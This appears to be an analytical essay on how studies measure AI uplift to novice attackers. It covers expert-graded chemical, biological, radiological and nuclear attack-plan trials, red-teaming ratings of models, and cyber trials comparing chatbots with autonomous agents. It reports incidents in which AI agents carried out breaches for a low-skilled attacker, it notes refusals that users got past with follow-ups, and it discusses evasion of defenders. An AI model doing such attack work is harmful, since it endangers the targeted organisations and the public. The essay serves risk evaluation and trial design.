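Most studies of AI and weapons involve no laboratory work. Participants write down what they would do, with or without a model, and experts judge whether it would work. This costs far less than a laboratory trial and can cover the parts of an attack that no researcher would let anyone try. But experts can overestimate or underestimate how much a model helps. In the largest study of this kind, two expert panels gave answers that differed more than sevenfold on the same question about the same plans.

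### How the grading works

The largest study, which Gupta and colleagues ran for Amazon, had 527 participants. Each participant got a scenario that fixed the weapon, the target and the budget, along with a page about the imagined attacker's life and motives. They then had six hours to write a plan in the first person. One group used an ordinary search engine, and another used an unreleased AI model. A third group planned with the search engine, then spent four hours on a second day revising their plans with the model.

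The researchers measured how much better plans were when people wrote them with the model from the start (generative uplift), and how much people improved their own plans when they revised them with it (revisionist uplift). The revision comparison is less reliable because nobody revised a plan without the model, and four more hours with a search engine might also have improved the plans.

The graders were 67 experts in two panels. The technical panel was mostly scientists who had a PhD or were close to finishing one. The operational panel was made up of specialists in terrorism and organised crime, some with long careers in the military, intelligence or police. At least two members of each panel read every plan. Technical experts scored each stage for accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale and estimated its chance of success. Operational experts estimated whether security forces would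 stop the attacker and whether the non-scientific parts would work.

Graders had to rate each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, so a plan could look good at every stage and still be unlikely to work. Five stages that each have a 70% chance of success give the plan a 17% chance overall. Both panels therefore also estimated the chance that the whole plan would release the weapon as intended and the chance that it would cause the planned harm. In every domain except the nuclear one, that harm was at least 100 casualties.

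The experts did not know which plans came from people with the model, and staff deleted remarks such as "the LLM told me". Another expert graded the plan if two scores were at least three points apart or two probabilities were at least 30 percentage points apart. The researchers then averaged the grades. They called uplift "material" if the model improved plans by at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure. The improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and it had to appear in both new and revised plans.

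### Reading more into a plan than the writer knew

Gupta and colleagues told graders not to supply missing details, but also not to mark down a plan for brief bullet points if they were fairly certain that the writer could have said more with more time. This is fair to participants, since a real attacker might have months, but graders then have to guess what the writer knows. An expert who reads a short bullet point knows everything that belongs under it and, because of the curse of knowledge, may credit the writer with the same understanding.

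This kind of generosity can hide uplift. People without a model probably write sparser plans, which leave more gaps for graders to fill. Suppose the control arm's plans deserve 4 out of 10 and the AI arm's deserve 6. If graders add 1.5 points to the sparse plans and nothing to the detailed ones, the measured difference shrinks from 2 points to 0.5.

Graders can also overestimate uplift when they credit correct detail that the participant couldn't use. A participant can copy instructions from a model without understanding them, and a grader who never meets the participant can't tell. Something similar happened in the Active Site trial, where many people whose requests for materials passed the original coding turned out to have an unworkable plan.

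Estimating probabilities is harder still, because the estimates are only projections, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, and graders never learn whether they were right. The figures for chemical attacks suggest how unrealistic such estimates can be. On average, the technical experts gave the plans an 11% chance of releasing the weapon and an 11% chance of causing mass casualties. An attack can't cause casualties without a release, so, taken literally, the experts thought that nearly every release would harm at least 100 people. Real attacks have rarely done so. In a database that the researchers used, 387 chemical plots led to 214 releases, and 11 of them caused 100 or more casualties:

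$$\text{experts: } \frac{11\%}{11\%} = 100\% \qquad\qquad \text{real plots: } \frac{11}{214} \approx 5\%$$

Some of this gap is justified, because the scenario involved a large public event and many real attackers probably had smaller aims. But the graders may also have given similar answers to two questions that sounded similar.

### Expert-level instructions without material uplift

Experts also judged 69% of the model's chemical instructions to be as good as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD in the subject, along with 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. Yet only the radiological plans met the criteria for material uplift.

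These results don't conflict. The experts compared the instructions with a good teacher's, not with what people found through a search engine. If the control arm found instructions that were nearly as good, the model could get a high rating and still add almost nothing. Participants also had to understand the instructions and build them into a plan. Good instructions don't make a hard task easy. The chemical and radiological instructions got almost identical quality ratings, but the technical experts put the chance of a release at 12% for chemical weapons and 28% for radiological ones when people wrote their plans with the model from the start.

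Another check was whether the model gave any scientific instructions. A conversation passed if any one reply contained both an instruction word, such as "steps", and a scientific word, such as "gram". In every domain, at least 96% of the plans involved a conversation that passed, but the check was so broad that a bread recipe would pass too.

The model may still have helped with biology, even though the biological plans didn't meet the criteria. A real gain could fall just short of 10% of the scale, or appear in new plans but not in revised ones. In at least one domain, the two comparisons gave statistically significant results in opposite directions. Among the radiological plans, the technical experts put the chance of a release at 28% for new plans but 17% for revised ones, perhaps because people who had already spent a day on a poor idea were reluctant to drop it.

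Amazon responded to the radiological result by changing the model's training and its content filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer met the criteria.

### How far graders agree

Researchers often report agreement between graders as a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. Gupta and colleagues don't report a coefficient or how often they needed an extra grader. But both panels estimated the same set of probabilities for the plans that involved the model, so we can compare their average estimates. The thresholds in the last column are roughly how often real plots got that far.

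| | Technical panel | Operational panel | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical: release | 11% | 23% | 55% |
| Chemical: mass casualties | 11% | 19% | 3% |
| Biological: release | 7% | 25% | 26% |
| Biological: mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% |
| Radiological: release | 23% | 25% | 7% |
| Radiological: mass casualties | 21% | 21% | 2% |
| Nuclear: obtaining and smuggling material | 8% | 14% | 17% |

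The panels agreed closely about radiological plans but not about biological ones. The operational panel's average for mass casualties from a biological attack was 7.5 times the technical panel's. The researchers compared the lower of the two averages with the threshold, so the biological plans fell below it. If they had used the operational panel's average, or the mean of the two panels (11.1%), the plans would have exceeded it.

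The technical panel is probably more trustworthy here, because the terrorism specialists may have assumed the science was right. But the people who knew the most biology gave the lowest figures, whereas the virologists who forecast the Active Site results gave the highest. One difference is that the forecasters had to imagine a beginner, while the graders could see the beginner's mistakes. Experts may be better at spotting errors in a plan than at predicting that people will make them.

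The thresholds are also unreliable. No biological plot in the database caused 100 or more casualties, so the 4% comes from four plots with at least 10 casualties. The 2% for radiological attacks comes from a single case with 50 casualties. Few real radiological plots led to a release, so the threshold for a release is so low that the chemical plans would have cleared it too.

The rule for bringing in another grader would miss some important disagreements. If one biologist gives a plan a 2% chance and another gives it 30%, no third biologist reads it because the estimates are only 28 points apart, even though one is 15 times the other. Averaging helps when experts err in different directions, but it can't remove an error that most of them share. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI models could do a first round of grading to save money, after careful calibration against human graders, but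 a model that matched those graders well would also reproduce their shared mistakes.

### Smaller trials in 2024 and 2025

Earlier trials with expert graders were much smaller. In 2024 RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. According to Gupta and colleagues, the plans' viability didn't differ significantly between the two conditions (P = 0.64). The models dated from the summer of 2023, and their refusals hindered the participants. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

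OpenAI's 2024 study tested 50 biology experts and 50 students, some with GPT-4 and some without. It found at most mild uplift, which wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. If that difference is real, experts who judge a model by how much it helps them will overestimate how much it helps a student.

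In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic reported a much larger effect from trials that gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

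These ratios are hard to interpret because Anthropic hasn't published the rubric. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that the control group's baseline was 25% and that Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the baseline. If the maximum score was 100%, the highest possible ratio was 4, so no model could have reached the threshold.

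Anthropic calls these trials imperfect proxies, since they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and an attacker's persistence. In 2024 it also ran a wet-lab pilot with eight people and found no evidence of uplift, though everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The pilot used fairly basic tasks and an earlier version of Claude, so it doesn't contradict the later result.

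### Better plans that would still fail

In 2026 Anthropic ran a plan-writing trial with biologists who had PhDs but no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored each protocol on a 96-point rubric and counted how many of 18 possible critical failures it contained, which are mistakes that would each be enough to ruin the procedure. Anthropic reported the results in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and safety.

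The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten people with Claude Opus 4.6. Their protocols were also significantly better than those of the six people who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete one. The text of the system card gives only the critical failures. Secondary accounts give average scores of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 without AI, but another account puts the score without AI at 0.27. Anthropic's chart includes an earlier trial with its own control group, which may explain the discrepancy.

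Small differences in the number of failures may not mean much. People with Opus 4.6 averaged one more failure than people with the older Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours rather than three. With only ten people in each group, chance could also explain the difference.

Fewer failures don't necessarily bring a plan much closer to working, either. If any one failure is fatal, a protocol with four is as useless as a protocol with seven. As an illustration, suppose the 18 failures are equally likely and independent. If people make $m$ of them on average, then

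$$P(\text{no critical failure}) = \left(1 - \frac{m}{18}\right)^{18}.$$

About 0.03% of protocols would have no failures if the average were 6.6, compared with about 0.7% if it were 4.3. So a model could raise the chance of a sound protocol more than twentyfold and still leave it below 1%. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 as notable, and at 1.8 the chance would be about 15%. A modest further improvement in the average could therefore matter much more than the one from 6.6 to 4.3.

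Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and a person who tried a protocol might find and fix some of them, so a plan with four mistakes is still a better start than one with seven. However, Anthropic warns that even a perfect protocol for this task would be difficult for experts to carry out.

### When the expert both uses and rates the model

In Anthropic's expert red teaming, the same person uses the model and rates it. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview, rating its uplift from 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the resulting attack scenario from 0 to 3. The median uplift rating was 2, which means the model gave specific information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, which means its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Nobody gave it a 4, which would have meant it was comparable to a world-leading expert.

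These ratings describe what the model does for an expert. A rating of 1 means the model can summarise published work about as well as a junior specialist. A virologist may have little use for that, but a novice who can consult a junior specialist might get much further than one with a search engine. A low rating could therefore hide uplift for novices, while a high rating could exaggerate it if the model's information is useful only to someone who already knows the field.

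Several testers thought the model helped most in the areas they knew least about. One cautioned that people may simply be worse at noticing errors outside their own field. If so, novices could be more impressed than anyone and the least able to tell when the model was wrong.

Most of the experts who used Mythos Preview arrived at scenarios they thought had only narrow gaps. But when ten biologists with PhDs and no weapons background wrote scenarios with the model, outside graders judged none of the scenarios both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. This suggests that expert red teamers get more out of the model than other people would. The comparison is rough, though, because the experts rated their own scenarios and the biologists didn't.

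A model's rating can depend heavily on which expert gives it. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it had three chemistry experts rate the model. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0, the rating for a model that offers nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search.

Anthropic also reports an exercise in which five PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. But good writing may have hidden differences between the plans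 that would have appeared in practice. The specialists did notice a trade-off between resistance genes that was missing from the model's output.

The red teamers found errors in Mythos 5.1's advice that a novice could easily miss, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them into their plans.

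Based on this evidence, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. (As a precaution, it already treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known ones.) In June, Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, but called it "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

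Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic's decision but objected that it relied too heavily on the opinions of a few experts. They also objected that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, though it had for some other risks. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, calls Anthropic's evaluations for this threshold "largely vibe checks" and attributes the shift away from formal tests to models repeatedly reaching the top scores on them.

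The reviewers wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts. That would reduce the influence of any one opinion, such as the chemist's rating of 0, but it wouldn't show whether the chemist was wrong, because there is no real outcome to compare the ratings with.

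## Novices in cyber operations, from chatbots to agents

Cyber security researchers can test whether a plan works by building a practice system and seeing how far people get when they attack it, instead of asking experts. Many of these exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants prove they have broken in by submitting a piece of text hidden on the target. In 2026 RAND used the same set of challenges twice and got very different results for novices. In the trial it published in May, people with AI chatbots mostly did little better than people without them. In the retest it published four weeks later, an AI agent solved every challenge.

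### What the chatbots of 2025 did for novices

RAND ran the trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues gave half of their 157 participants AI tools and the other half none. Participants had eight hours to work on challenges that formed three attack chains and covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI group used chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

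Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, even with AI. On the easiest chain, novices gained 18 percentage points from AI, while participants with more technical skill gained only 5, but RAND's estimates generally weren't statistically significant.

An 18-point gain may sound too large to be chance, but it isn't in groups of this size. Suppose the 157 people were split evenly between two skill tiers and two arms, which gives about 39 in each group, and that 30% of novices finished without AI and 48% with it. The 95% interval for the gain would then be

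$$0.18 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{39} + \frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{39}} \approx 0.18 \pm 0.21,$$

or anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39. The comparison between the tiers is shakier still. On similar assumptions, the 13-point gap between novices and technical participants has a margin of about 30 points either way. RAND suggests that AI may narrow differences in skill, as other studies have found, but this trial can barely distinguish that from no difference at all.

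Among participants who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These figures weren't significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, they probably took longer than the strongest novices in the control arm, so the comparison would understate how much time AI saved.

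The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of the AI arm, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what novices got from the models with their safeguards on. Participants in the Active Site trial had models without safety classifiers, which makes the two trials hard to compare.

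Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and thinks the chatbots gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Gains at the start of a chain can almost vanish by the end. As an illustration, suppose a chain has four stages, AI raises a novice's chance of passing the first from 40% to 70%, and the chance of passing each later stage stays at 50%. The completion rates are

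$$0.4 \times 0.5^3 = 0.05 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7 \times 0.5^3 \approx 0.09.$$

A 30-point gain at the first stage shrinks to about 4 points in completion, which a trial of 157 people would almost certainly not detect. The Active Site trial had a similar pattern: people in the AI arm probably got further, but no more of them finished than in the other arm. A tool that got novices through the later stages could therefore have a much larger effect than the chatbots did.

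### The same challenges with an agent

Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs its own programs, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour and the whole set for less than $20. The researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck.

In the rough model of a novice's success, a person with a chatbot has to draw out the right answer, follow it and carry it out, and the invented figures gave a success rate of about 6%. An agent does most of that work itself. Let $m$ be the agent's success rate when it works alone, and $s$ the chance that a novice manages to install it, point it at a target and keep it running. Then

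$$P(\text{success}) \approx m \times s.$$

If $m$ is 80% and $s$ is 70%, the novice succeeds 56% of the time. As the software gets easier to use, $s$ approaches 1 and the novice's chance of success approaches the agent's.

An evaluator who has learned from chatbot trials that novices waste most of a model's help might raise the forecast for novices from 6.3% to 6.7% when a new model is right 95% of the time instead of 90%. If novices can use the new model as an agent, that forecast is too low by a factor of eight, using the figures above. This underestimate is the opposite of the song tappers' mistake, and an evaluator who has taken the trials seriously is more likely to make it. Novices' success wouldn't jump in the same way in a laboratory where a person still has to handle the cells.

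### How much of the change comes from agents

RAND's retest changed two things at once, because the models were newer as well as working as agents. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model can complete alone, measured by how long it takes a human expert, was doubling every 4.7 months. RAND describes the trial's chatbots as the frontier of August 2025 and the retest as a picture of April 2026. Over those eight months the trend implies growth by a factor of

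$$2^{8/4.7} \approx 3.3,$$

so better models might have solved more of the challenges even as chatbots.

A live contest at an American university lets us separate the two. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 competitors, who had 24 hours to attempt 17 newly written challenges. They could use a chat assistant that ran on three Claude models. The researchers also gave the challenges to four agents that ran on the same models.

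The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95. Claude Code, with a model that the students also had, would have come third. The best agent would still have come fifth with only Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models in RAND's trial. So agents made a large difference even with models from 2025. The model mattered too, because the best agent's score fell to 1,100 with the much weaker Claude Haiku 3.5.

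The agents had the advantage of up to three attempts at each challenge, and the researchers had put the challenges into a format that software could read. Human teams did better on reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. But the chat logs suggest that people often added very little. Before the contest, most participants said they wanted to understand a command before running it. In practice they rejected fewer than 1% of the assistant's commands, and typically pasted the output back 23 seconds after receiving a suggestion. The person who wrote the challenges thought that users had become an interface between the AI and the computer, and an agent doesn't need that interface because it can run commands itself.

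High-scoring teams contributed by telling the assistant what they suspected and what they had noticed, such as a server that seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Others repeatedly gave it a whole challenge in the hope of a better answer, which worked only 13% of the time. One student asked the assistant to explain things instead, and came second among the 12 people with no experience in any of the subjects, but said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

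Tang and colleagues also report that skill with AI could partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. Among people with little security knowledge but high AI expertise, 64% got intermediate or high scores. Among those with neither, 85% solved at most one challenge. But the study defined high AI expertise as having already solved more than five security challenges with AI. These people had practised what the contest tested, so the result is weak evidence about people who use chatbots all day for other work.

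### When researchers play the novice

Researchers, not novices, typed the prompts in RAND's retest. That substitution may overstate what novices can do, since Oxford's simulated patients did much better than real people. RAND's researchers left cyber knowledge out of their prompts, but they still knew that every challenge had a solution and what a finished one looked like. They also recognised when a process was stuck, whereas a novice might have kept waiting or concluded that the attack had failed. In at least one run, an agent also built on progress that a different model had already made on the same target.

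However, an uninformed request to an agent is easier to imitate than an uninformed description of an illness, because a patient has to choose which symptoms to mention, while an attacker can just tell the agent to break into a system. In the university contest, the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". If real people write prompts like that, RAND's prompts were probably realistic, at least for challenges that come with a written description and a known target.

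A real attacker has to find a target first. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* describes a study by two Israeli security companies in which agents attacked well-defined targets quickly and cheaply, but did much worse when they had to choose targets and set priorities themselves. Even if RAND's prompts contained no cyber knowledge, the set-up depended on some, because someone had already chosen a machine with a weakness in it.

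Some research about novices observes them even less directly. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, presents a benchmark of eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might attempt with help from mid-2025 models. ("Script kiddie" is slang for someone who attacks with programs other people wrote.) The researchers divided each task into steps in advance, and knowing the steps is much of what a novice lacks.

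Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial in which novices direct agents. The closest study is *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a case study of one person. An undergraduate with no hacking experience used an agent system on five challenges from Austria's national contest, and the researchers compared her results with reports from 29 people who had tried the contest. They conclude that the system made it easier to get started by giving her an overview and some structure. But she was not new to computing, having spent about six years operating and engineering computer systems. The project also lasted almost a year, and she was one of the paper's two authors.

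Press reports conflict on which teams benefited most from AI in NeuroGrid, a much larger contest. The 72-hour event on the training platform Hack The Box included 120 teams using agents and 958 human-only teams. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of the AI teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, and the AI teams' advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), however, reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones.

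Part of the confusion may come from treating a low rank as a sign of low skill. A team of professionals who lost interest after an hour would also finish near the bottom. Teams also chose whether to compete with an agent, and those that set one up may have been more motivated or more able to begin with. Either headline could therefore be right about the contest but wrong about what happens when a novice gets an agent.

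### Practice systems and defended ones

RAND also used vulnerable systems as targets, with nobody monitoring or defending them. Sperisen and colleagues think future tests need defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. They add that AI may be helping defenders too, which a test of attack alone leaves out.

AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses to find, have had the same limitation. When AISI described them in its trends report, they had no active defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off an alert. Models have been beating them quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that one model had completed every range AISI then had. AISI built a harder one, and Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2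 Astra have now beaten it too.

Detection could change the odds a great deal. Suppose an attack takes 20 actions and defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each one, independently of the rest. The chance of getting through unnoticed is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36,$$

so an agent that always succeeds on an unwatched system would be caught almost two-thirds of the time. A skilled operator might know which actions to avoid, and a novice wouldn't know to ask. Against a defended network, then, the value of the user's own skill could return, unless the agent learns to be careful without being told.

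There is some evidence that it hasn't fully learned this yet. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, one of the companies behind the study of target selection, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses across a range of targets. But none of its attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded, and it scored 52% for evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

Many real networks are far from fully hardened. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and outperformed nine of the ten professionals. Existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, so ARTEMIS's performance clearly depended partly on the skill of the people who built it. However, a novice can download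 ARTEMIS if anyone releases it. About 18% of its reports were invalid, and a novice would have more trouble than a professional telling which ones.

### Low-skilled attackers in the field

Some evidence comes from real attacks rather than tests. In June 2026, researchers at OALABS published an analysis of more than 1,000 agent sessions that one attacker had left on a compromised server. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he mostly gave Claude Code vague instructions and left it to work out the details and carry out the attacks. The sessions document breaches of at least 14 companies but show no sign that he made any money.

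This case is hard to reconcile with the idea that novices can't use agents against real companies, though it is less certain how little the man knew. A short, vague prompt is poor evidence of ignorance, because an expert who trusts an agent might write the same thing. His mistakes are better evidence. He asked Claude to edit a résumé with his full name on it, and he later confirmed his home internet address to the agent. But those mistakes show that he was bad at hiding his identity, and he may still have known how to break into computer systems.

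The account also doesn't give the number of companies he failed to breach. If his chance against each company was only 2%, he would have needed about 700 targets to breach 14. An agent lets a novice make that many attempts with little effort. So even if an evaluator correctly forecasts that a novice will nearly always fail against a particular company, the novice may still do a lot of damage.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, another analysis of logs that attackers left behind, puts more weight on skill. Novices could make working malicious tools, but the tools did little and the novices struggled to improve them. Advanced users got far more out of the same kinds of model. Talos also found people who fit neither group, such as an operator who knew a lot about sending bulk email but needed AI to do the programming. Classing him as a novice because he couldn't code would overlook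 his expertise in bulk email.

The two accounts may differ because the attackers wanted different things. An attacker can break into a poorly protected company in one session, and the agent can often tell whether the attempt worked. But a tool that must keep working for months needs someone who notices when it goes wrong. If this explanation is right, agents will raise novices' success most at tasks with a clear end point, which are also the tasks that contests and cyber ranges use.

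Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled account holders used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Anthropic rated 33% of the account holders as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second half. In its longer analysis, Anthropic concludes that the most sophisticated attackers are no longer the only ones who work across a whole attack chain.

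The small gap between 16 and 20 techniques shows that unskilled people attempted a wide range of things with AI, but it doesn't measure whether they succeeded. Anthropic considers the count a poor guide to danger. A state-sponsored spying operation that received Anthropic's maximum risk score used 30 techniques, about as many as many medium-risk users did. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify, so the rise in risk could partly reflect changes in whom it catches.

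Public reports show AI agents doing more of the work in cyberattacks, but give less information about who uses them. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published cases, lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI did some of the attack work itself in 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%). The site includes only attacks that people noticed and wrote up, and those involving agents may be overrepresented because they are newsworthy. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports the country's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents, of which four succeeded. The attackers may have been experts, and these cases can't establish a success rate, because failed attacks are harder to notice and to trace to an agent.

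Even when a report describes the attackers, their skill can be hard to judge. CyberScoop covered a set of operations that used Claude and were partly carried out by undergraduates at a Chinese university. An undergraduate might be a first-year student following orders or one of the best young hackers in the country.

The security company CrowdStrike warned in October that low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). Like the virologists' figures for the Active Site trial, this is an expert forecast about novices, and CrowdStrike sells protection against these hackers. Incident reports could show by late 2027 whether the forecast was right, if investigators record what the attacker knew as well as what the agent did.

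## How to design a study that observes novices

Incident reports are written only after attacks have happened, so to check a forecast like CrowdStrike's sooner, researchers have to watch novices attempt a safe version of the task. Researchers can still repeat the experts' mistakes if they choose badly who counts as a novice, what help the novices get, or how many to recruit.

Most of the advice on these choices is recent. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and the interviewees expected three of the studies never to be published, for commercial or security reasons. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines drawn from fields such as medicine and economics, though nobody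 has tested whether following them improves studies.

### Recruiting novices

An expert asked to picture a novice may think of a student who chose the subject. Researchers can make the same mistake in a trial by recruiting whoever is easiest to reach. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how AI developers report chemical and biological tests. Its 28 criteria cover benchmarks, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift trials. There, they warn that some organisations test their own staff, or only people with a security clearance, who may know far more than the attackers of concern.

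Researchers can't recruit terrorists for a trial, so they have to decide which of an attacker's traits matter and recruit other people who have them. They should measure education, subject knowledge and experience with AI before assigning anyone to an arm. For trials of fewer than 500 people, the 2026 guidelines advise grouping participants by these traits and randomising within each group, so that one arm doesn't get most of the skilled people by chance. Even with these measurements, a trial may be too small to show who gains most from AI, because comparing AI's effect between two groups takes about four times as many people as measuring its overall effect.

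It is harder to match participants' motivation to that of real attackers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest paying an hourly wage with bonuses for progress, because many attackers would be persistent. But as Paskov and colleagues note, bonuses also give participants in the control arm a reason to cheat.

### What the control arm may use

A control arm with too few tools makes the model look more useful than it is, because the model gets credit for things people could have found on the web. Cheating has the opposite effect. Suppose AI doubles success from 10% to 20%, and a fifth of the control arm secretly uses it. The control arm's success rate becomes

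$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 12\%,$$

and the risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.67.

Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, and kept the two arms in separate rooms. Four of the 76 people in the control arm later admitted to some use of AI, and excluding them didn't change any conclusions. Others may have used AI without admitting it, so some researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend an amnesty at the end of a study, when participants can admit to using AI without losing money.

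"Without AI" is also getting harder to define as AI spreads through search engines and websites. METR found that some programmers wouldn't join a study that might make them work without AI, and novices who agree to give it up for eight weeks may become similarly unusual. Researchers could instead compare each new model with the previous one, but they might then miss a large gain that builds up in small steps. If each of four models raises novices' success by a factor of 1.3 over the last, no single comparison looks alarming, but the four together nearly triple it ($1.3^4 \approx 2.9$). One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. A study that compares models should therefore keep a fixed reference point, such as a group without AI or a group using one old model.

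Vaccaro and colleagues want a third condition in which the model does the task alone. If people using the model do badly, that condition shows whether the model lacked the answer or the people failed to get it. In a laboratory study, a chatbot can't grow cells, but it could still attempt the planning.

### AI training, model versions and time

A trial of people who have never used a chatbot may mostly measure that inexperience. In interviews by Paskov and colleagues, one person who worked at an AI company expected such novices to show little uplift at first but thought they might succeed after six months of learning about the tools.

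In the Active Site trial, both arms took a four-hour course that included no examples from the study's tasks. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if only the AI arm takes a course, it might also teach some biology, and researchers would attribute the effect to the model.

A four-hour course may not give novices enough practice. Alongside the control arm, a trial could have two AI arms, one with a short course and one with weeks of practice. This would help settle whether novices in trials mainly lack practice, but the third arm would require 50% more participants.

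The model can also change during a study. One interviewee designing a cyber study noticed that the same model refused more requests after an update. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available to researchers. Hong and colleagues chose to keep the AI arm's models current, and gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August 2025. Everyone in that arm got the new models at the same time, so the comparison between arms was still fair, but the result reflects a changing set of models and can't be attributed to any one of them.

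A study that lasts an afternoon repeats the error of judging a novice by a single attempt. A longer study gives people time to learn from failure, but also more time to cheat, share advice or drop out. Whatever the length, it helps to record when each person succeeds, because one trial can then show how many people would have finished by several deadlines.

### Choosing and registering the outcome

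Researchers can't ask novices to make a dangerous virus, so they need a harmless task that resembles it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking how well performance on the harmless task predicts performance on similar tasks, and suggest an $R^2$ above 0.25 as the minimum. That threshold is lenient, because it corresponds to a correlation of just 0.5 and leaves up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers also can't safely check whether performance on any of these tasks predicts performance on the dangerous one. Finally, one task covers only one route to harm, so finding no uplift on it doesn't rule out uplift on other routes.

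The outcome should depend as little as possible on anyone's opinion. Instruments measured most of the results in the Active Site trial. When people have to judge the results, the 2026 guidelines call for blinded graders and a minimum level of agreement between them, such as 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

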